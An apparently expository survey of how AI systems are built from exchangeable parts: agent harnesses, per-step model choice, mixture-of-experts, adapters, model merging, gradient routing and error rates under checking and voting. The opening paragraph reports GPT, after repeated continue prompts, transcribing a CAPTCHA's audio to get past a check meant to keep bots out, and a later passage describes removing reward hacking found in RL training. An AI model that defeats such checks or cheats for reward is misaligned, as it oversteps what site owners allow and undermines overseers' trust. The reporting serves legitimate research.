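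An exchange can also change behaviour that matters for safety. In one task, a website required GPT to pass a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. The runs in PI and DeepSeek Harness ended there and scored zero. But OpenJiuwen automatically sends the model a message to continue if it stops without marking the task as complete. After two such messages, GPT installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and finished the task with full marks. Checking the model's behaviour in PI would not have revealed this.

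The detailed cases from the logs mostly concern Kimi and GPT, so it is less clear why Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands. Connection errors at Kimi's provider interrupted 25 of the model's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures because they reasoned that a more robust harness would have recovered.

### Comparing an exchange with a rerun

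Liu and Han used reruns to measure how much results vary by chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal, single-tool harness mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. If exchanging the harness changes no more results than a rerun does, the exchange has no visible effect.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical change of harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a typical rerun. A typical change of model changed 26%. No harness reliably solved tasks that the others failed. For two models, Liu and Han examined tasks that only one of two harnesses solved in the first run and only one solved in the second. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the other harness succeeded the second time in seven.

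Testing four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks gave more precise estimates. Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each model made twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the 90% confidence interval excluded any difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

A single run could still be misleading. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the larger set, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points. In the rerun, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. This difference was statistically significant, and Liu and Han would have reported it as a harness effect if they had seen only that run. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

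They did find exceptions, and which harness did better depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses. This is probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed. Claude Code's responses reached its limit in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase is consistent with this explanation but was not statistically significant.

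By contrast, OpenCode was 14 percentage points ahead of mini-SWE-agent when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model, so an advantage that appears again in a rerun may still not carry over to other tasks.

Cost differences were larger but also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Sending less text at each step didn't guarantee a saving. Mini-SWE-agent begins with about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code, yet it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the model took more steps and the conversation grew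 with each one.

### Why other comparisons found larger differences

Li and colleagues' results conflict less with Liu and Han's than they seem to. Neither group found a harness that was better for models in general, but both found large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. Both also traced some of these effects to the same kind of fault, such as a harness that doesn't resume a response after the length limit cuts it off.

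The tasks probably explain part of the remaining difference. The widest contrasts between Claude and GPT come from Terminal-Bench 4, where a run can last up to eight hours and one command that never returns can waste all of it. On TUA-Bench, GPT's score varied by only about 5 points across the four harnesses. Zhang and colleagues likewise limit their claims about harnesses to long tasks, where an agent must use tools and recover from errors many times.

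Earlier comparisons reported even larger spreads. Liu and Han cite one in which six harnesses differed by 23.8 points with the same group of models, and another in which five harnesses differed by 27.4 points with a single model. In the second, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. An adapter is the code that passes a benchmark's tasks to a harness and collects the results. The full adapter added 54 points, about twice the spread between the five harnesses, so a low score in such a comparison may only reflect a poor adapter. Most earlier comparisons also ran each pairing only once, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

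Neither problem explains every large difference. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which one OpenAI model's score changed by nearly 48 points between a harness designed for coding and a general-purpose one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable, and that people credit models with gains that come from harnesses.

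Their own experiment used three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses of increasing sophistication. The simplest had no means of retrying a failed step, and the fullest checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of 100 coding tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
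|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. There were nine ways to choose two models and two harnesses to compare, and in six of them the models' ranking reversed when the harness changed. Zhang and colleagues take these reversals as evidence that the model and harness interact.

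The harness effect makes up about 88% of the variation in this table, and no interaction effect is larger than 2.3 points. Every model improved with each better harness. The decomposition suggests that the ranking changed so often because the models were almost equal from the start. Small differences, including chance ones, were enough to reverse their order. The experiment is good evidence that a harness can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that these models are hard to exchange.

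The share of variation due to the model or the harness therefore depends heavily on which models and harnesses researchers include, so neither percentage applies to AI systems in general. Adding a very simple harness raises the harness's share, as it did here, and adding a weak model raises the model's share, as it did on Terminal-Bench 4.

Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing a "harness card" with every score, covering details such as the tools, context management and retry rules. To compare models, researchers should either use one harness for all of them or test at least two models in at least two harnesses. The first method takes less work, but its ranking holds only for that harness. The second can reveal an interaction between model and harness if researchers run each pairing more than once.

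### Adapting one harness to many models

Developers can reduce the interaction effect by adjusting a harness to each model. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that uses the same basic loop for seven families of models, with small adapters for each family's typical behavior. In 61 of 66 cases, it matched or exceeded the scores that vendors had published, usually from other harnesses.

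The habits are specific. GPT models work best when they can edit files with a particular patch command. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files but better with separate ones. It also confused line numbers with file contents. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls helped them test their ideas instead of only reasoning about them. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50.

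Gupta and colleagues provide evidence that one harness can serve many models, but only after someone has found what works best with each model family and adjusted the harness to suit. This work adds to the integration cost *Z* in Clark and Baldwin's model. It also recurs because, as Gupta and colleagues warn, adjustments for one model's quirks can make the next model perform worse.

### Models trained on one harness's records

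Training can create these habits. Developers of smaller coding models often train them to imitate records of an agent solving tasks. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, note that publicly available collections of these records come almost exclusively from the OpenHands harness. They tested how models trained this way perform in another harness. One of them, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solved 49.7% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

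Comparing it with the untrained model it came from shows how much of the loss is due to training:

| Percentage of tasks solved | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After training | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Gain | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The untrained model also did worse in mini-SWE-agent, by 11 points, so training accounts for about 18 points of the trained model's 29-point drop. The trained model still does better in every harness, but its gain over the untrained model in mini-SWE-agent is only about a quarter of the 24.5 points it gained in OpenHands. The two OpenHands scores come from earlier publications, so differences in testing conditions may also contribute.

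Other models' scores fell even further. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B dropped from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool requests. Better translation between the formats might fix that. Training on records in several formats didn't solve the wider problem. A model trained this way kept its score in Claude Code but fell from 50.5% in OpenHands to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

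Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn a harness's conventions for planning, such as how to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. They trained a model on 576 successful records from Claude Code, each with a written plan followed by the work itself. Its score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. When the model also wrote its own plan before starting, the gains were 13, 3.4 and 7 points. They conclude that the model acquired a general planning skill. The gains in all three harnesses support this, but the gains were much larger in Claude Code, which supplied the records, and a difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

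### Choosing a model for each step

Models also interact with each other when a system uses several. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied systems that call a language model at a fixed series of steps. Each step can use a different model, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching a million with ten models and six steps.

One system had two steps. The first found an entry in a long table, and the second solved the problem in that entry, which always had the form "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" The comparison counts as 1 if it is true, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems correctly but often picked the wrong entry. The best system that used one model for both steps answered 30% of the questions correctly, while the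 system that used Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second answered all of them correctly.

Replacing one model at a time might not lead to this combination. Suppose the system starts with GPT-4o mini at both steps. Switching only the first step to Claude doesn't improve the final answers, because the second step still goes wrong. An engineer who judges each exchange by the final score would reject Claude, even though it is part of the best system. Clark and Baldwin's model assumes that an owner can recognise a better part by testing it, but here a fault in another part prevents the test from showing that Claude is better.

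Chen and colleagues propose having another language model judge the output of each step separately, then choosing the model that does best at each step. In the two-step system, this method found the perfect combination after trying 10 of the 25 possibilities. On four existing benchmarks, the systems it selected scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best system that used one model throughout. All the models date from 2024, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age.

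Chen and colleagues prove that this method finds the best combination if the ranking of models at one step doesn't depend on the models at the other steps, and a better model at one step never makes another step worse. They acknowledge that these conditions don't always hold. When the conditions fail, choosing the best model for each step separately may not give the best system.

In another of their systems, three models each answered a factual question, and three more then debated which answer was right. When GPT-4o filled all six places, its three first answers to one question were the same wrong number, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose. When GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini gave the first answers instead, one answer was correct, and the same GPT-4o debaters picked it. A model's value in one place therefore depended on which models filled the others. Three copies of the model that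 answers best on its own can do worse than a mixture that includes weaker models.

Switching to a stronger model can also make a system perform worse. Thangarajah and colleagues had one model write a plan for repairing software and a much smaller one carry it out. The smaller model solved 57.8% of tasks with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 54.2% to 56% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model overall. They suggest that Opus's plans may have left out steps that the smaller model needed. The gap is small enough that a rerun could change it. Plans from either Claude model still worked far better than the smaller model's own plans, with which it solved 48.2% of tasks.

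## Building a model itself from separate parts

Replacing a whole model is a large step for a developer who only wants to make it better at programming or remove what it learned from one publisher's articles, so researchers have tried to build models from separate parts. The parts work together only if their training made them compatible, and how a method makes them compatible largely determines which ones a developer can replace later.

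### A gate and its experts

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several feed-forward networks serve as the experts, and the gate is also called the router. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output as

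*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest and sets all other weights to zero. In a common version, it then turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1. Two selected experts with scores of 2 and 1, for example, get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for any one token. It can therefore store as much as a large network while running at the cost of a much smaller one.

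Developers choose this design mainly for efficiency. They train the gate and all the experts in a single run, so separate teams can't develop them in parallel. If an engineer deleted an expert from the finished model, the gate would choose the next-best one. But the other experts learned to produce outputs that add up well with the deleted expert's outputs, so the new sum might not work.

### Whether experts have recognisable jobs

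Removing or replacing an expert would be most useful if a person could name the task it performs. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do perform nameable tasks, but very narrow ones. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert's output was largest and asked it to describe what the expert did. A second language model then used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from those where it wasn't. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

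In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what experts contribute to a layer's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the output into about a million features, of which only a few are active at once. Because the layer adds up the experts' outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight, they could calculate each expert's share of every active feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest share averaged 51%, although the largest gate weight averaged only 23%. One expert in that layer mostly handles Java code, and another handles web page code.

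*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that each expert does several unrelated jobs rather than one neat job. For each expert, the paper identified the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B.

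Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, two unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Second, developers usually penalise a router for overusing some experts. If the text in one training step covers only a few subjects, the router must spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty.

Herbst and colleagues also studied OLMoE-1B-7B, so the disagreement can't come only from the choice of model. A description based on an expert's 20 strongest responses can be accurate for those responses but miss what else the expert does. Lasy and colleagues examined what leads the router to choose an expert, which is different from what the expert then contributes.

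Other findings suggest that experts don't divide simply by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three models, a small group of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless they train for it explicitly. Even the Java expert is only one of 128 experts in one of 48 layers. Removing it would probably leave much of the model's knowledge of Java in place, and might damage something unrelated.

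### A small correction to fixed weights

A low-rank adapter leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small trained correction to it. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. *A* reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and *B* expands these to 4,096 again. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. However, the correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions.

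The online shop could train one adapter on its product names and another on the tone of its replies, at the same time and on different machines. Removing an adapter is exact, because subtracting *BA* restores the original weights. Using both adapters gives *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂, which is easy to compute, but neither training run included this combination. Each adapter changes the inputs to later layers, so the other adapter has to process inputs that weren't in its training. An adapter also depends on the exact weights it was trained to correct, so the shop will probably have to retrain its adapters if the vendor releases a new version of the model.

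### Adding up the changes from separate copies

In model merging, several teams start from copies of the same model and tune each copy for a different purpose. Someone then adds the changes together:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ*[(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + … + (*θ*ₖ − *θ*₀)].

Here *θ*₀ stands for all the weights of the original model, *θ*₁ to *θ*ₖ are the weights of the tuned copies, and *λ* scales the copies' changes from the original. When *λ* = 1/*k*, the merged model is the plain average of the copies. The merged model is no larger than the original, and developers can tune all the copies in parallel. A developer who has kept each copy's difference from the original can subtract one later.

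The changes can interfere because they all affect the same weights. If one copy raises a weight by 0.02 and another lowers it by 0.02, the two changes cancel out. Averaging also weakens a change that only one copy has. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on mathematics. The original model scored 8.1 and a copy trained on mathematical text scored 50.4, but averaging that copy with others kept less than a quarter of the gain, for a score of 17.5.

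The problem gets worse as the copies become more different from one another. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) merged copies tuned for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. When the copies had received only the final stages of training, merging raised the overall score from 31.3 to 36.9. In a second test, the copies also went through mid-training, which continues a model's basic training on a large collection of text from one field. The merged model then scored 6.5 and was almost useless. Mid-training usually helps a model learn a new field, so training that improves a copy on its own can also make it unfit for merging.

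### Experts trained on data that nobody shares

An early alternative, Branch-Train-Merge (2022), trained copies of a model on different fields. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the copies stay separate and the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to copies that suit the text. A successor, Branch-Train-MiX, turns the copies into the experts of one model but then trains them together on all the data, which is impossible if the data's owners won't share it.

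FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids joint training by having every data owner train an expert alongside the same fixed public model. The institute first trained this model, which has 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner then builds a mixture of two experts from it. One expert is the public model's feed-forward network, which stays fixed, and the other starts as a copy of that network and is trained on the owner's data. The attention layers also stay fixed. Since every new expert is trained to work with the same public expert, the new experts should also work with one another.

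The router needs similar treatment, because ordinary training would require everyone's data. FlexOlmo calculates an expert's score as **r**ᵢ · *x*, where **r**ᵢ is a list of numbers belonging to that expert alone. An owner starts with an average representation of its documents and adjusts the list while training its expert. Joining the experts then only means stacking their lists into one matrix. But each owner has compared its expert only with the public one, never with the other owners' experts. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number, *b*ᵢ, to each new expert's score, so that it has to beat the public expert by a margin:

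**r**ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ > **r**ₚᵤ₆ₗᵢ꜀ · *x*.

They can also tune the joined router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

The full model has 37 billion parameters and eight experts, four of which are active at a time. Its seven additional experts were trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts, which simulated private data. Across 31 tasks, the full model scored an average of 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best version of Branch-Train-Merge. Shi and colleagues describe the gain over the public model as 41%, but these averages imply about 24%.

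The shared reference point accounts for much of the success. In a smaller test with four experts and no tuning of the joined router, the average score was 46.7 with the coordinated training and 38.8 without it. Some interference remained in the full model. On mathematics, the joined model scored 48.5, compared with 53.1 for the mathematics expert alone, and the code score fell from 21.0 to 17.2.

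Training the experts separately also led to a lower score than pooling the data. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with twice the computing power averaged 51.5. When the ordinary model used the same computing power as FlexOlmo but only half the data, it averaged 46.3.

Removing an owner's contribution is simple because the owner's data affected only that owner's expert and the expert's list in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. Sharing an expert can still reveal some of its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection, the mathematics expert reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word within ten attempts. The joined model reproduced 0.7%, and the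 public model, which was not trained on the collection, reproduced 0.1%.

### Replacing one expert in a finished model

FlexOlmo's experts learn from ordinary text, but developers also train models to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison and colleagues tried to extend the method to this later training and found that the fixed reference point hindered it. Tool requests use special tokens that the starting model had never learned. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with all the shared layers fixed, and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, required changes to the attention layers as well.

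Their method, BAR, therefore allows some shared layers to change during each expert's training and averages the different versions afterwards. It then trains only the router, on 5% of the instruction examples. These are the scores for a starting model with 7 billion parameters, the joined model with four new experts, and two models retrained on all the new fields together:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
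|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retrained without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retrained with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning. BAR comes close to full retraining, which requires the checkpoint from before mid-training and all the data.

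Morrison and colleagues also replaced the code expert with one trained using newer data and reinforcement learning, leaving the other experts unchanged and retraining the router. The new expert was 20.7 points better at code than the old one when tested separately and 16.5 points better in the joined model. No other category changed by more than 2 points. A better mathematics expert kept a larger share of its advantage, 13.0 of 13.9 points. This is strong evidence that parts of a model can be interchangeable, at least when the replacement comes from the same starting model and follows the same procedure.

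The saving grows with the number of fields. A developer that adds *k* fields one at a time and retrains on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2 sets of data. With separate experts, it processes *k*. For ten fields, that is 10 sets instead of 55. However, training each expert next to a fixed one takes somewhat more compute than training it alone.

But the new experts harmed some of the model's earlier abilities. The chat score fell from 48.9 to 43.4 when Morrison and colleagues added the mathematics expert and to 38.5 with the code expert. Retraining also lowered it, though only to about 43 or 44. The joined model also needs a lot of computation to run. It scored 48.2 overall with four of its five experts active but 36.8 with three, so it gains little of the efficiency that developers usually want from mixtures of experts.

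Replacing the starting model is harder still, because all the other experts then need retraining. The part most worth replacing may also be the hardest to replace, as with the language model in the shop's system.

### Knowledge that developers can switch off

FlexOlmo can remove a collection of data because the data's owner kept it separate from the start. Developers who train one model on mixed data can try to get the same result by controlling which weights each example changes. Training normally calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight to improve the model's prediction. Gradient routing blocks part of this adjustment so that examples about a chosen subject change only certain weights. Setting those weights to zero afterwards should remove what the model learned about the subject.

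In an early test, *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. A model's *loss* is higher when it predicts text less well. Even after further training on virology, removal had raised the loss by 0.182 on texts about dangerous biology and by 0.032 on general educational texts.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version at Anthropic's fellowship programme, called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a removable group, *θ*_forget, and the rest, *θ*_retain, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

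- For text labelled as the unwanted subject, it sets the gradient for *θ*_retain to zero, so only the removable weights learn.
- For text labelled as safe, it sets *θ*_forget to zero while the model makes its prediction, so that the model learns to work without those weights.
- For everything else, it trains all the weights as usual.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, then removed the part meant to hold its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. This part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. After the removal, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without them. It kept some knowledge of the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, predicting articles on them better than a model trained without all four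 subjects but worse than one trained without biology alone. General ability fell by as much as it would have with 5% to 6% less training computation.

The knowledge seems to have been largely absent from the model, not just hidden. Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, as many as the model trained without any of the four subjects needed. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

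Selective gradient masking also works when some labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the weights set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on just under a million tokens of it. Once training on labelled examples has concentrated Spanish in those weights, unlabelled examples mostly change the same ones. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, so they don't show whether anyone could use the models to do harm. A user could also supply the removed knowledge in a prompt.

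Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same technique to remove reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They added removable units to a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, they used a monitor that recognised only one way of cheating to decide which examples should change only those units. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before they removed the units and almost never afterwards. After removal, its success rate on arithmetic puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. In other settings, the method often reduced performance on the intended task, partly because useful skills can end up in the units that developers remove.

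*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that adds a small module for each restricted subject to the feed-forward network in every layer of a model. The main network is always active, while each module can be switched on or off. Unlike a mixture of experts, the model has no learned router. Labels on the training data determine which module learns from which data, and the developer can later choose which modules a particular user may have. Five modules would allow 32 combinations from a single training run. The modules can still interfere with the rest of the model. According to the paper, switching them on at random too often during general training makes general performance worse.

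AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, reports evidence that one such model can approximate several models trained without different categories of dangerous data. The tests covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

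## How errors add up or are caught when work is divided

Dividing work among several components creates more places where something can go wrong. It can also make errors easier to catch, because a checker can examine one step's result before the next step uses it. Simple arithmetic can estimate the size of both effects, but its assumptions often fail in practice.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a system works through ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the final result is right only if all ten steps are. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a correct result is

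0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now add a checker after every step. It catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry, which is also right 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and all ten succeed together 89% of the time. Of the remaining 1.2% of errors in each step, 1 point comes from errors that the checker missed and only 0.2 points from failed retries. A better checker would therefore help more than a second retry.

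Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

| Arrangement | One step succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 60% |
| Checker after every step | 98.8% | 89% |
| The same, but it also rejects 10% of correct work | 98.3% | 84% |
| The same as the second row, but a retry succeeds only half the time | 97% | 74% |
| Checker only at the end, which can send back the whole chain once | 95% | 79% |

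A realistic success rate for retries may be half, since a model that misread a customer's question once may well misread it again. Checking only at the end is less effective than checking every step. It also takes more steps, an average of 13.2 per task instead of 10.4, because the system has to repeat all ten steps in about a third of cases.

Checking each step requires a way to judge that step's output on its own. In the online shop, a checker can immediately compare an order record with the customer's name. It is harder to tell whether the retriever found the best passage until the language model has tried to use it. The arithmetic also holds only if every error makes the final reply wrong, but a good language model may ignore an irrelevant passage and still write a correct reply.

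### Three answers and one vote

If no checker is available, a system can have three components do the same step and take the majority answer. If each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of them err in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of cases. Suppose instead that half of each component's errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, that makes all three fail together. This happens in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each component errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases, twice as often as before. Adding more components can bring this down towards 5% but never below it. Testing each component separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still errs 10% of the time.

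Programmers who work separately can make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. They ran each program on the same million test inputs. Most of the programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than independent errors would explain.

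Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, but whatever its cause, it makes a vote among models less reliable.

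Buying models from different vendors reduces shared errors only a little. After accounting for accuracy and other differences, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their designs and companies differed. If the shop upgrades both its language model and its answer checker, both may become more accurate, but the checker may also become less likely to catch the errors that remain. The same problem arises whenever similar models judge one another.

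Agreement between pairs of models doesn't determine how much a combination can gain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that if a system always returns an answer from one of its models, its accuracy can't exceed

1 − *β*,

where *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit applies to routing and voting alike, and the average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to calculate it. An example with three models and four questions illustrates why:

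| Question | Models that err in case A | Models that err in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Z | X |
| 3 | Y and Z | Y |
| 4 | none | Z |

In both cases, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair of models has exactly one error in common. A perfect router could answer all four questions correctly in case A but only three in case B. If models that miss the same question give the same wrong answer, a majority vote would get one question right in case A and three in case B. The shop therefore needs to know which questions its models get wrong together, and whether it plans to route or to vote.

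*β* can be small even for models with many errors in common. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a difficult benchmark, or about 1.3%. A perfect router could have answered nearly all the rest, but only by knowing which model to trust on each question. On some of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

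### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when each step is small enough that a model nearly always gets it right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

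Their system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives only the information necessary for that move, so a long history can't confuse the model. MAKER requests the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards responses in the wrong format, because a formatting mistake may be a sign that the reasoning is wrong too. If the model gives the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right move wins with probability

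1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The assumption of a single wrong alternative is pessimistic, since wrong answers that differ from one another are easier to outvote.

Suppose *p* is 0.99. With one call per move, the system would make its first error after about 100 moves on average. With *k* = 3, it would have a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and with *k* = 4, a 98.9% chance. Raising *k* by one makes an error on a given move about 99 times less likely and adds about one call per move. Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the whole task without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length before answering.

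Each vote has to cover a very small piece of work. If each answer contained 100 moves, only 37% of answers would be entirely correct, and most votes would go to wrong answers. Fine division is therefore an advantage here, although firms with too many modules did badly in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation. The difference is that the simulated firms didn't know how their decisions depended on one another, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave their system a correct definition of each step in advance. They don't show how a system could find a good division by itself.

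Ordinary work rarely comes with such a definition. A complaint about a kettle doesn't determine whether the shop should first check the order, the returns policy or the manufacturer's warranty. If the system divides the task wrongly, voting on each step only makes it carry out the wrong steps more reliably. The puzzle can also be described completely by the positions of its disks, whereas an agent repairing software may need information from any of thousands of files and may not know in advance which ones.

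The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step. A model that tends to get a particular step wrong will usually do so each time the system calls it. If *p* were 0.4 for one move, a vote with *k* = 4 would lower the chance of getting that move right from 40% to 16%. The whole solution could then succeed at most 16% of the time, however reliable the other moves were.

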